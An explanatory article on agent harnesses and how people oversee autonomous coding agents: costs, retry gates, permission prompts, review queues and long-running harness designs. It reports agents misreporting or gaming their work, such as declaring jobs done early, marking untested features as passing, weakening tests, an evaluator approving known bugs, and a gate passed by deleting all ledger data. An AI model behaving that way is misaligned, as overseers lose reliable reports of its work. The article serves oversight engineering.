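# Agent harnesses and human oversight of autonomous coding and task agents

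## What an agent harness is and what oversight of an agent involves

Software engineers now use the term "AI agent" to mean a language model that takes actions through tools, in a loop, towards a goal. A language model by itself only produces text, so it can write a command but cannot run it or see the result. Other software, called the harness, has to do that. Claude Code from Anthropic and Codex from OpenAI, two widely used coding agents, each consist of a model with a harness around it. The harness supplies the tools, assembles the text that the model receives, runs checks and limits what the agent may do. People oversee an agent largely through its harness, which can pause for permission before running a command or save a copy of a file before an edit.

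Most research on harnesses concerns agents that write code. Agents that browse the web or search the scientific literature are built the same way, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), though they differ in what they can observe and what they can damage.

### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose a developer types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts" (an example from Anthropic's developer documentation), where auth.ts is a code file. The harness first assembles a prompt from the vendor's standing instructions, a description of each available tool, any saved project rules, and the developer's request, then sends it to the model. The model replies with a tool call, which is a request to act in a format that the harness can execute. In this case, the request is to run the project's tests.

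The harness runs the tests, adds the output (three failures) to the text so far, and sends everything back to the model. The model's next reply contains calls to read auth.ts and the matching test file, and the harness returns their contents. The third reply contains calls to edit auth.ts and run the tests again, and all three now pass. The fourth reply is a plain sentence reporting that the bug is fixed. The loop stops because this reply contains no tool call.

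The loop ends when the model stops requesting tools, whether or not the bug is fixed. In this run, a test supports the model's closing sentence, but the loop would also have ended if the model had written that sentence without running anything. Developers therefore add other stopping rules. A cap of two turns would have ended this run before the edit. A spending cap is less exact because the harness can determine the price of a reply only after it arrives, so the total can exceed the cap by the price of that reply or more. If a rule blocks a tool call, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result and usually tries another approach or reports that it could not continue.

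Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven harnesses and found the same seven parts in nearly all of them: the loop, the connection to the model, the tools, memory and context management, safety and permissions, coordination of several agents, and a way for users to add features. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, is about 100 lines of Python, with a loop, one tool that runs shell commands, a list of messages, and caps on cost and steps. Claude Code has 43 tools. Codex combines written policy rules, a model that reviews requests for approval, and a sandbox, which is an isolated environment that restricts which files, networks and systems the agent can reach.

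The tiny harness's reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size. The comparison is loose because the scores come from different models and dates, but it suggests that much of a commercial harness serves purposes other than passing benchmark tests. The purposes Barbaste and colleagues name are safety, recovery from errors, cost control and extension.

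### What counts as a harness

People commonly describe an agent as a model plus a harness, which makes the harness everything except the model. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, proposes a stricter definition with four conditions. During the task, the software must run a loop in which each step depends on what the last one revealed. It must give the model tools that can change something outside it. It must manage what enters and leaves the model's context. Finally, it must include at least one control that works even if the model does not cooperate, such as a cap on tool calls rather than an instruction in the prompt.

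The two definitions classify some real systems differently. Macedo requires a harness to select context by its content, but mini-SWE-agent keeps its whole history, so a strict reading of Macedo's definition excludes it. Barbaste and colleagues adopt the core of that definition but still count mini-SWE-agent as a harness. The broad sense is more practical for comparing studies, and it covers most of what older papers call a "scaffold". Some writers reserve that word for what engineers assemble before a run starts, but *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) drops the distinction on the grounds that a running harness keeps rebuilding its own scaffold.

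Agent harnesses are easily confused with developer frameworks and with test software. A developer framework is a library of parts for building agents, whereas a harness is the assembled system, ready to run. Chase (2025), in *Agent Frameworks, Runtimes, and Harnesses*, drew this distinction between two products of the software company LangChain, but admitted that it was blurry. Programmers have long used "test harness" for code that runs other code under controlled conditions, and benchmark makers use "evaluation harness" for software that gives a finished agent a series of tasks and scores the results. An agent harness is part of the agent itself, surrounding the model and operating while the agent works.

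### Why the loop is costly

Models read and write tokens, numbers that each stand for a word or part of one. Providers charge by the token, and every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call. In the bug fix, the harness resent the whole conversation at each step. Codex does this too, and Bolin (2026) acknowledges in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that the total data sent over a conversation therefore grows quadratically.

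Take a fixed prompt of 10,000 tokens and suppose that each step adds 2,000 more, in replies and tool results. The first call sends 10,000 tokens, the second 12,000 and the fortieth 88,000. The total over 40 steps is

40 × 10,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 39) = 400,000 + 1,560,000 = 1,960,000 tokens,

although the last call holds only 88,000 tokens of distinct text. If each step adds 1,000 tokens instead, the total falls to 1,180,000. If the run takes 80 steps at the original growth, the total rises to 7,120,000, more than three and a half times as much for twice the steps.

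Caching lowers the price of this repetition. The provider stores its processing of text it has already handled and charges less when the next request begins with exactly the same text. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes and, on most models, a tenth of the normal price to read it back. In the 40-step example, the harness stores 88,000 tokens and rereads 1,872,000, so the bill equals the price of about 297,000 ordinary input tokens, or 15% of the uncached figure. Because the repetition remains, halving the growth per step would still cut this bill by about 41%.

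The discount is also easy to lose. As Anthropic's *Prompt caching* sets out, the cache covers the tool descriptions, then the standing instructions, then the messages, and a change at any point invalidates the cache for everything after it. By the same arithmetic, changing the list of tools just before step 40 would make that step about ten times as expensive as normal. Bolin describes a bug in which Codex listed some tools in an inconsistent order and kept missing the cache.

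Records of actual runs are consistent with the arithmetic. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) found that cached text made up 94.75% of all tokens and the model's output 0.36%, or about 260 tokens reread for each one written. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) found that rereading's share of the cost rose with context length, from 13% to 53% in one collection of runs and from 30% to 73% in another.

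A harness can raise costs by discarding too much text. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites a test in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool output raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to recover what it had lost. The saving in the example assumes that the missing text was useless. Harnesses for long tasks can shorten or replace the context in several ways, each of which risks removing something the agent needs.

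### Four forms of oversight

A person can exercise control over an agent before it starts, before a particular action, while it works, and once it has finished.

Limits set in advance work without anyone watching the run. A developer can cap turns or spending, block a tool, or confine the agent to a sandbox. In the bug fix, a rule that allowed only the test command would have blocked a stray command to publish the code. Limits can prevent whole classes of action, but only those that somebody foresaw, and tight limits also stop useful actions.

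Approval requires a person to accept a specific action or plan before the agent carries it out. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a manual mode, in which the harness asks before file edits and shell commands, and a plan mode, in which the agent explores the code and proposes a plan without editing the source files. Refusing an action can prevent irreversible harm, such as the deletion of a database, while refusing a plan can prevent competent work on the wrong problem, such as weakening tests to make them pass. Both depend on the person understanding the request. In recent versions of Claude Code, interactive sessions start by default in a mode where a second model, a classifier, reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones, so users who want to approve actions themselves must select that option.

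A user can interrupt an agent before it finishes a run. In Claude Code, pressing Escape cancels the tool call in progress, and the user can also type a correction that reaches the model once the current calls finish. Interrupting can save hours of work in the wrong direction, but it cannot undo a command that has already taken effect, and it requires someone at the screen. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes single runs at OpenAI that last more than six hours, often while the engineers sleep.

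The last step is review of the results. A person reads the changes, often in a pull request (a proposed set of changes that waits for acceptance into the main code), and can keep bad work out of the product. Claude Code also saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can restore the earlier version. These checkpoints cover only files. They can't undo a message to a customer or a change to a remote database, so review comes too late for such actions. Automated tests can replace part of the reviewer's work, but Böckeler's *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) lists faults that neither conventional checks nor reviewing models catch reliably: misdiagnosed problems, unnecessary features and misunderstood instructions.

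### From tool use to "harness engineering"

The loop was in use before it had its current name. ReAct, a 2022 method, had a model alternate between written reasoning and actions and feed each result into the next step. Barbaste and colleagues trace most current agents to it. SWE-agent followed in 2024 and gave a model special commands for viewing and editing files. Its developers substantially raised scores on SWE-bench by redesigning those commands without changing the model, which Guo and colleagues consider the first experimental demonstration that the interface matters.

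In October 2025 Chase was only starting to see the phrase "agent harness" more often. On 5 February 2026 the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto used "harness engineering" for the habit of changing an agent's instructions or building it a tool whenever it makes a mistake, so that the mistake cannot recur. Hashimoto (2026), in *My AI Adoption Journey*, did not know whether the industry already had a term for this. Six days later Lopopolo published a post with the phrase in its title, which described a product with about a million lines of code, none of them written by hand. Böckeler (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, a memo of 17 February, pointed out that the post's text used the word "harness" only once, that OpenAI has an interest in the story, and that the post included little about checking whether the product behaved correctly. Accounts differ on who coined the term. Some credit Viv Trivedy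 of LangChain, who wrote the first full definition.

### The claim and the evidence for it

Osmani (2026), in *Agent Harness Engineering*, holds that a decent model in a great harness outperforms a great model in a bad one. Lopopolo adds that people remain in charge, with the slogan "Humans steer. Agents execute". Together, these views contain three claims, any of which could be true without the others.

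One is that the same model completes more work in a better harness. This effect is hard to isolate because vendors train models together with their own harnesses, so a model may do badly in another harness merely because that harness is unfamiliar. Willison (2026) reports that Gabriel Chua, an OpenAI employee, acknowledged such joint training for the Codex models. *When Agents Fail* (2026) argues for crossed comparisons, with several models each running in several harnesses, and found that a particular pairing could help on one benchmark and hurt on another.

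Oversight tools give people control only if the people using them catch problems. A permission prompt gives control only if the person who sees it refuses dangerous requests, and a review does so only if the reviewer finds the faults.

The remaining claim is that unsupervised agents waste effort or leave code that is hard to maintain. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* summarises research in which agents opened the same file repeatedly, kept retrying without progress and carried on after reaching a working solution. Lopopolo's team at first spent every Friday cleaning up after its agents. It later gave most of that work to other agents, so it is unclear how much of the supervision has to come from people.

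Different kinds of evidence bear on these claims. Calculation, as in the token example, shows what follows from stated assumptions but not whether real agents meet them. Design documents describe how a vendor intends a system to work. Controlled experiments can establish that changing the harness changed the results, though mostly on short tasks with ready-made tests. Trials with people can show whether reviewers notice a bad action or a faulty change, but they usually involve small groups in artificial settings. Usage records, code repositories and surveys cover real work on a large scale, but people who give agents more freedom may also have easier tasks or more experience, and these influences are hard to separate. Case reports prove that something can happen but give little indication of how often, and many of the reported successes come from companies that sell the agents.

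## What calculation predicts about checks, retries and approvals

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and the task fails if any step is wrong. The chance that it gets all N steps right is then 0.99^N, which is 37% for 100 steps and falls below one half at 69 steps. If the agent were right 99.9% of the time, the chance would be 90% for 100 steps and would not fall below one half until 693 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) concludes from this arithmetic that gains in accuracy that look small on a single step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish.

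### A gate every ten steps

A harness can also raise the odds of success without a better model, by checking work before it proceeds. A gate is a check, by a test, a model or a person, that decides whether work may proceed. In this example, a gate follows every ten steps, and the agent redoes any rejected segment from the last accepted state. Let q be the chance that a ten-step segment is good, here 0.99^10 = 0.904. The gate's false-accept rate, a, is the share of bad segments it accepts. Its false-reject rate, b, is the share of good segments it rejects.

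On each attempt, the agent produces a good segment that passes with probability q(1 − b), and a bad one that passes with probability (1 − q)a. The agent repeats the segment until something passes, so the chance that an accepted segment is sound is

q(1 − b) / [q(1 − b) + (1 − q)a].

With a = 0.10 and b = 0.05, the probability that an accepted segment is sound is 0.859 / (0.859 + 0.0096) = 0.989. Ten accepted segments are all sound about 90% of the time. The gate passes 87% of attempts, so each segment takes 1.15 attempts on average, or about 15% more work, not counting the checks. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the same expression as an upper limit that no number of retries can exceed.

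| Gate on a 100-step task | a | b | All steps sound | Steps run | Checks run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 37% | 100 | 0 |
| Every 10 steps | 0.10 | 0.05 | 90% | 115 | 12 |
| Every 10 steps | 0.50 | 0.05 | 58% | 110 | 11 |
| Every 10 steps | 0.10 | 0.30 | 86% | 156 | 16 |
| Once, at the end | 0.10 | 0.05 | 85% | 243 | 2 |
| After every step | 0.10 | 0.05 | 90% | 106 | 106 |

False accepts harm the result more than false rejects, which mostly waste work. A gate that misses half the bad segments loses most of its benefit, but one that wrongly stops 30% of the good segments lowers success by only four points, though the agent has to repeat a lot of work. This holds only if the agent can try again. Iyengar reports a case with a single attempt, where a model that screened software patches lowered the share of solved problems from 32.5% to 25.1% because it rejected correct patches.

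The placement of checks affects the amount of work more than the outcome. With one check at the end, the agent must redo all 100 steps after a rejection. Checking after every step saves nine steps of work but requires about 106 checks. Frequent checks therefore suit automatic tests that use few resources better than human reviewers. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applies the small-step approach by splitting a task into the smallest possible pieces, but it assumes that somebody has already defined the steps, which is rarely possible in real software projects.

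The same gate also gives less protection when the work is harder. If the agent gets a segment right only 10% of the time, then with a = 0.10 and b = 0.05, only 51% of the work the gate accepts is sound. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found this pattern in code generation. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and further attempts at the remaining hard tasks mainly produced wrong code that passed the tests.

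The value of a can be well above 0.10, so 0.10 is not a safe default. In *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026), the tests visible to the harness accepted 69 answers from one model, 25 of them wrong, and rejected 39, all wrong. The value of a was therefore 25/64, or 39%. For a second model it was 11/67, or 16%. The rate also depends on which model writes the code. Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs passing a fixed set of tests rose from 1.5% for a weak model, Vicuna-7B, to 31% for GPT-4o. Both models are now old, but a team that upgrades its model and keeps its tests may still have a weaker gate than before.

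### When a permission prompt is worth asking

A permission prompt is a gate on a single action, with a person as the check. Let h be the chance that the action is harmful, L the loss if it goes ahead, d the chance that the person refuses a harmful action, and c the cost of the interruption. Without a prompt the expected loss is hL. With one it is h(1 − d)L + c. The prompt is worth asking when

h × d × L > c.

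Suppose an approval prompt costs $2 of a developer's time and the developer catches 80% of harmful requests. For a command with a one-in-1,000 chance of doing $10,000 of damage, the prompt prevents $8 of damage on average, so it is worth the interruption. For a file edit with the same chance of doing $100 of damage, it prevents 8 cents, so it isn't. If developers sometimes refuse harmless actions, the prompt must prevent enough damage to cover the cost of those refusals too.

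*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives practical rules that fit this formula fairly well. It recommends more scrutiny for actions that affect other people or cost a lot (a larger L) and for actions the agent has not taken before (a larger h). Its rule that irreversible actions always need approval fits less well, because deleting a temporary file is irreversible but hardly worth a reviewer's time.

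The formula treats d as fixed, but people who see many prompts may read them less carefully. Suppose an agent takes ten risky actions a day, each with a 1% chance of causing a $1,000 loss, and 90 routine ones, each with a 0.01% chance of the same loss. A developer who sees only the ten risky requests catches 90% of the harmful ones, which averts $90 a day. If the harness asks about all 100 actions and the catch rate falls to 30%, the prompts avert about $33. Asking about everything would avert more only if the catch rate stayed above 83%, and the extra harm averted would still have to justify 90 more interruptions. The harm a new prompt averts must therefore outweigh both the interruption and any harm the developer misses elsewhere because of it. The catch rates here are invented, and measuring real ones requires trials with people.

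When several agents share one person, a question from one agent delays the answers to the others. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that can either search for missing information or ask the person for it. The model assigns separate penalties to notifying the person, the time spent answering and the delay. They prove that no ranking that scores each agent's question on its own is optimal. An agent with other work may do better to ask early, since the answer can arrive while it continues. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that considered pairs of tasks together cut the total penalty by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules. The model assumes that the person always answers correctly, so it leaves out the fall in attention.

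### Review as a queue

When agents submit work faster than people can review it, a backlog builds up. A reviewer who has eight hours a day and spends 48 minutes on each pull request can review ten a day. If agents submit twelve a day, the backlog grows by two a day and reaches 40 after 20 working days. Unless the team adds reviewers or slows the agents down, the reviewer can keep up only by cutting the time spent on each pull request to 40 minutes.

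Waits become long well before the reviewer runs out of hours. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard result from queueing theory, which gives the average wait as

ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + v)/2 × the average time per review,

where ρ is the share of the reviewer's capacity in use and v measures how much the review times vary (their variance divided by the square of their mean). With v = 1 and 48-minute reviews, the average wait is 3.2 working hours at 80% of capacity and 15.2 at 95%.

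AI-written work can lengthen waits even when it reduces the average human time per task, because that time becomes more variable. In Bartolucci and Vivo's example, a person needs about an hour to do a task by hand. Reviewing an AI draft takes half an hour, but 15% of drafts contain an error that the reviewer misses and that needs a long repair later. The average human time per task falls to 0.85 hours, while the variation term v rises from 0.10 to 1.25. When a new task arrives every two hours, their formula gives an average wait of 42 minutes with AI and 33 without it. Using AI shortens waits only when tasks arrive faster than about 0.76 an hour, when the manual queue is close to its limit.

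A busy reviewer also has good reason to check less. In the same model, a draft deserves review only if its chance of containing an error exceeds θ/(κK), where θ is the value of the reviewer's time, κ is how quickly review removes errors and K is the loss from an error that escapes. The condition for a permission prompt is similar. A longer queue raises θ because each minute spent on one draft delays all the others. When Bartolucci and Vivo made risky drafts more common, the threshold for checking rose from a risk of about 11% to about 33%, so the reviewer approved more drafts without checking them just as the drafts got worse. This raises the value of a in the earlier table.

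Studies of agent-written pull requests show signs of this pressure. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) describes a growing gap between the number of pull requests agents submit and the capacity to review them. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, among agent-written pull requests with a recorded review, 58% had reviews from agents only and 8% from humans only, though people may also look at changes without commenting.

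### What a harness can prove about its own limits

*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proves that a suitably built harness always stops, regardless of how good the model or the reviewer is. The paper's basic unit has a worker (the agent), a gate that the worker cannot edit, and a limit of m attempts. A counter rises by one with each attempt and never falls, and the loop ends when the counter reaches m.

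Larger jobs link many such units. A late failure may show that a finished unit was wrong, so the harness reopens that unit and restores its attempts. If each unit had its own repair allowance, two units could keep reopening each other forever. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore use one allowance, R, for the whole run, which caps total attempts at (R + 1) times the sum of the units' limits. With four units of three attempts each and R = 2, the operator can calculate before starting that the run will take at most 36 attempts. The proof assumes that each call to the agent and the gate eventually finishes, and it excludes runs that are waiting for a person's approval.

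The spending limit works in a similar way but applies to elapsed time. The harness stops the agent at the declared limit and reserves part of that time for a written handoff. It lets a running check finish, because an unfinished check produces no result, so a run can exceed its limit by the time allowed for one check. In the software that Bhardwaj and colleagues released, that allowance equals the limit, so a run can take up to twice the declared time.

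The proof guarantees that the harness never marks a job as done without a passing verdict from every gate, but it doesn't show that those verdicts are correct. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 gate defects in their own catalogue of 69 task loops, all of which had passed review. One gate checked that a ledger's debits equalled its credits and that every transaction had a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, so deleting every transaction was the quickest way to pass.

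After repairs, the gates accepted none of 209 deliberately damaged files. Bhardwaj and colleagues then froze the gates and tried a new kind of damage, which kept a file's structure but removed its content. The gates accepted 14 of 60 such files. A false-accept rate of 23% would lower the 100-step example from 90% to about 77%. The damage was artificial, so the rate for an agent's ordinary mistakes could be higher or lower. But the result shows that a perfect score on the tests that guided the repairs is weak evidence that the gates will catch other kinds of damage.

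The limits also need testing. One loop with a 120-second limit ran for more than 300 seconds because the harness checked the time only between attempts. In 65 of the 69 loops, the limit was 60 seconds for ten attempts, although a real agent's typical turn took 48 seconds. Nobody had noticed the mismatch because the limit had never stopped anything.

Raising the attempt limit also raises the chance of accepting wrong work. If an agent never gets the work right and the gate wrongly accepts each attempt with probability a, the probability that it accepts at least one of m attempts is 1 − (1 − a)^m. With a = 0.10 and ten attempts, that is 65%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly warns that rerunning an unreliable test until it passes selects for work that passed by luck.

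### Where the assumptions fail

The opening calculation assumed a constant, independent chance of error at every step, but real agents do not behave that way. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered after a first mistake. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared short and long tasks over 23,392 runs. One model, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 76% of short tasks. Under the calculation's assumptions, it would have succeeded on 33% of tasks four times as long, but its actual success rate was 22%.

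Success on long tasks can also be higher than the calculation predicts. Across all ten models in that study, average success fell from 76% on short tasks to 51% on long ones, while the same calculation applied to the average predicts 34%. Averaging strong and weak models together accounts for part of the difference. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, also reports departures from the simple formula in both directions.

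Agents can do better than the formula predicts partly because they can correct their own errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative model in which each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and each later step has a 5% chance of turning an uncorrected error into permanent failure. An agent that never notices its errors survives 100 steps about 10% of the time. If it has a 25% chance per step of noticing and fixing them, it survives about 60% of the time. The paper also examines 95 failed runs, which a language model annotated, and those results are less encouraging. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

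Retries are not independent of earlier attempts either. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. They also cite figures showing that edits by SWE-agent, an early coding agent, eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. If retried segments in the 100-step example succeeded at that lower rate, the example's overall figure would drop from 90% to 82%, and the extra work would rise from 15% to 22%.

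Retrying can make results worse. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) considers a detector that flags suspect answers, of which a share π are wrong. If a retry fixes a fraction R of the wrong flagged answers and spoils a fraction D of the right ones, replacing every flagged answer helps only when πR exceeds (1 − π)D. In the paper's experiment, the gain was just eight questions.

*VerifierBench* (2026) tested checking programs written by models and found that 88% to 96% of false rejects came from programs that rejected everything. Retrying cannot get past such a gate. If b = 0.05 means that one gate in twenty always rejects, rather than that every gate errs 5% of the time, then only 60% of runs get through ten gates, and the rest get stuck.

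The most serious problem for oversight is a gate that misses the same faults as the agent. Requiring work to pass a second gate as well can never let more bad work through, but how much it helps depends on how often the second gate misses the faults that the first one missed. Suppose the 100-step example has two gates, each with a = 0.10 and b = 0.05. If their errors are independent, 1% of bad segments pass both, and overall success rises from 90% to 99%. If the second gate also misses 80% of what the first one misses, 8% pass both, and success rises to 91%.

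Models tend to fail together. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite related work in which two copies of one model handled successive parts of a task, and both failed on 90% of the tasks on which either failed. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of competition mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight model judges. Using the majority of nine judgements instead of a single judgement raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 51% to 53%. On graduate-level science questions, though, the same change cut false accepts by a quarter and raised overall success by one to five percentage points.

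## How harnesses keep long work on course

The calculations above treat a long task as a chain of segments that each start from a sound state, but real agents rarely start from one. A large job doesn't fit in one context window, and the agent that continues the work has only the information the harness passes on. Engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI have described how their harnesses handle this, and researchers have studied the problem by reading harness source code.

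### Compaction and context resets

As the context window fills up, most commercial coding harnesses use compaction. The model summarises the earlier part of the session, the harness replaces that part with the summary, and the same agent carries on. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) reports that, in the versions tested, Claude Code began compaction at about 160,000 tokens (80% of its window) and Codex at about 245,000 (90%). An agent that starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 2,000 per step, as in the earlier cost example, would reach Claude Code's trigger point after 75 steps and Codex's after about 118.

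Harnesses differ much more in how they shorten the context than in their core loops. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) finds the same core loop in Codex, Claude Code, OpenCode, Goose and Gemini CLI. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compares the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and finds seven strategies for managing a growing context. Some strategies prevent this growth. AutoCodeRover allows at most 15 rounds of searching and shows no more than three full results per query, while Prometheus gives each stage of the work its own message list and clears it before a retry. This avoids the cost of summarising and the information it loses, but the designer has to predict where the context will grow. Aider, Codex and OpenHands let the context grow and summarise it when it reaches a set threshold. mini-SWE-agent neither prevents the growth nor summarises, and it crashes if the context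 exceeds the model's window.

A summary can drop a detail that the agent needs 50 steps later, and it is hard to predict which details will be needed. Before summarising, OpenCode reduces the risk by cutting old tool output and keeping the most recent 40,000 tokens. Gemini CLI was the only one of Rombaut's 13 agents that checked its own summary, using an extra model call to look for lost information. OpenHands never deletes the original record and changes only the version the model receives. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a similar arrangement, in which a complete log sits outside the context window and the harness can fetch any part of it. The log makes lost details recoverable, but the agent still has to detect that something is missing.

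A context reset is a more drastic step in which the harness ends the session and starts a new agent with an empty context and a written handoff. The new agent doesn't inherit a long, muddled history, but it has only the handoff and the project files to work from. Each reset takes extra time and tokens while the new agent works out the current state of the project.

Anthropic adopted resets partly because of what its engineers call "context anxiety", in which a model starts wrapping up its work early as it nears what it takes to be its context limit. Anthropic's guidance of October 2025 said that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could track how many tokens it had left and might try to finish early as the number fell. It suggested telling the model that the harness would compact its context automatically, so it should not stop. Anthropic found that compaction was not enough for long application builds with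 Sonnet 4.5, because the same agent continued on a shortened history and could still rush to finish, whereas a reset gave the next agent an empty context window.

It is less clear whether newer models need resets. Anthropic's engineering posts report that early wrapping-up had largely or entirely gone by Claude Opus 4.5, and *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the resets "dead weight" on that model. In the talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours Without Losing the Plot*, Anthropic engineers Prabaker and Wilson (2026) instead say that Opus 4.5 did wrap up early and that the behaviour disappeared with Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models as recent as Claude Fable 5.2, still warns of the behaviour and still suggests considering a fresh context window instead of compaction, because recent models are very good at working out the state of a project from its files.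 Wilson advises testing both approaches on the task at hand.

### A feature list and one feature per session

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes a design built around fresh sessions. Its engineers had found that running an agent in a loop with compaction and a one-line request such as "build a clone of claude.ai" did not produce a web application of professional quality. The agent tried to build everything at once and ran out of context, so the agent in the next session had to guess what the half-finished code was for. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see how much already existed and declare the job done. Agents also marked features as complete after running small tests on the code, without noticing that the features failed when used from start to finish.

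In the November design, an "initializer agent" uses the first session only for setup. It expands the request into a list of features, more than 200 for the claude.ai copy. Each entry has a description, steps for testing the feature, and a field that records whether it passes. Every feature is initially marked as failing. One entry covers the "New Chat" button, which should create a fresh conversation, and the last of its five steps checks that the conversation appears in the sidebar. The initializer also creates a progress file, writes a script that starts the application, and makes a first commit in git, the program that most software teams use to track versions of their code. A commit is a saved state of the project that the agent can later restore.

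Every later session starts with an empty context and follows roughly the same routine:

1. The agent confirms which directory it is in and reads the progress file, the feature list and the recent commits.
2. It starts the application and tests the basic functions. For the claude.ai copy, that meant opening a chat, sending a message and getting a reply. It repairs anything broken before adding new code.
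3. It picks one unfinished feature and builds it.
4. It tests the feature in a real browser, clicking and typing as a user would.
5. If the feature works, the agent marks it as passing, commits the code with a descriptive message and updates the progress file.

The harness then keeps starting new sessions until no failing features remain. The list gives every session the same definition of the whole job, so an agent that finds 60 working features can also see the 140 missing ones. Working on one feature at a time makes a session less likely to end with half-built code. If an agent breaks the application, it can go back to the last working commit.

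Anthropic reports that browser testing greatly improved the results by exposing bugs that were not apparent from the code. But the testing tool did not show the agent the browser's own pop-up alerts, and features that relied on those alerts tended to have more bugs.

The "initializer agent" and the "coding agent" have the same tools, standing instructions and harness, and differ only in their first prompt, so the design relies more on files and routine than on specialised agents. The design is also slow. The instructions for Anthropic's demonstration code, which ZengLeiPro reposted as *Autonomous Coding Agent Demo*, specify 200 test cases and estimate 5 to 15 minutes per coding session. At one feature per session, the work would take between 17 and 50 hours.

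The weakest part of the design is its gate, because the agent that builds a feature also decides whether it passes. The prompt allows the agent to change only the pass field and says that deleting or editing tests is unacceptable. Anthropic stored the list in JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary text. Prabaker and Wilson point out that the format does not prevent such edits. An instruction in a prompt works only if the model follows it, so it does not meet Macedo's requirement for a control. A harness could enforce the rule by comparing the list with its last committed version and rejecting changes to anything but the pass field, but the agent could still mark a broken feature as passing.

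### A planner, a builder and a separate evaluator

The second design, which Anthropic published in March 2026, separates grading from building. Anthropic's engineers had noticed that agents confidently praised their own work even when a person could see that it was mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where no test can determine whether the work is good, but it also appeared in tasks with checkable results.

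Anthropic's explanation is that language models tend to judge the work of language models generously. This would apply to a separate evaluator too, and Anthropic found that separating the evaluator from the builder did not by itself remove the leniency. But it found it far easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a builder critical of its own work. Prabaker compares this to judging a meal, since people can recognise a bad dish without being able to cook a better one. The evaluator also works in its own context, without the history of decisions that led to the result. Anthropic did not test which of these factors matters most.

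The harness has three agents. The planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a full product description. It leaves technical details open because an early technical mistake would affect everything built on it. Wilson says the November design had this problem, since its initializer could list hundreds of features and commit later sessions to mistaken design decisions. The generator builds the product one feature at a time, in stages called sprints, and the evaluator tests the result.

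Before each sprint, the generator and the evaluator agree on what "done" means. The generator writes a file that proposes what it will build and how to verify it. The evaluator can object that the scope is too large, a test is too weak or an unusual case is missing. The two exchange files until they agree, before the generator writes any code. In one project, a program for making retro video games, the agreement for the level editor alone had 27 criteria. Detailed criteria are useful later because the generator can work out what to repair from a specific failure.

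When the generator finishes a sprint, the evaluator uses the running application in a browser and checks the server's responses and the database contents. It then grades the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. Each criterion has a minimum score, and a sprint that falls below any of them fails and goes back to the generator with detailed feedback. For example, if each minimum is 6 out of 10, a sprint that scores 4 on functionality and 9 on everything else fails, even though its average is 7.75.

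The evaluator was a poor tester at first. It found real bugs, then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. It also tended to test only the obvious paths through the application. Over several rounds, the engineer read its logs for verdicts that differed from a human judgement and rewrote its prompt to address them. The tuned evaluator caught faults such as an error in the order of the server's routes, which according to Prabaker had passed the unit tests, but it still missed bugs in features deep in the application. Anthropic doesn't give a false-accept rate for either version, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

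For visual design, the engineer wrote four criteria and gave the most weight to originality and overall coherence, because the model already did well on craft and usability. The engineer used sample designs with detailed scores to show the evaluator how to apply the criteria. The generator received the same criteria, and its first attempts were noticeably better than those of a model without them, even before the evaluator had given any feedback. Some of the benefit therefore came from telling the generator what good work looks like. As a side effect, a phrase in the criteria about the best designs being "museum quality" made the results look more alike.

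Separate agents may make the same mistakes if they run on the same model. Anthropic ran the first version of this harness on a single model, Opus 4.5. Rombaut raises the same concern about DARS-Agent, which uses one model both to propose actions and to choose among them, so the critic shares the proposer's biases. Moatless Tools can assign the scoring to a different model. A second gate that misses the same errors as the first adds little protection, as the earlier calculation showed. An evaluator that runs the application gets evidence that a model only rereading the code does not, but it is still limited to what it can perceive. When the harness built a music program, the evaluator could operate the controls but could not hear the music, which the engineers thought was poor.

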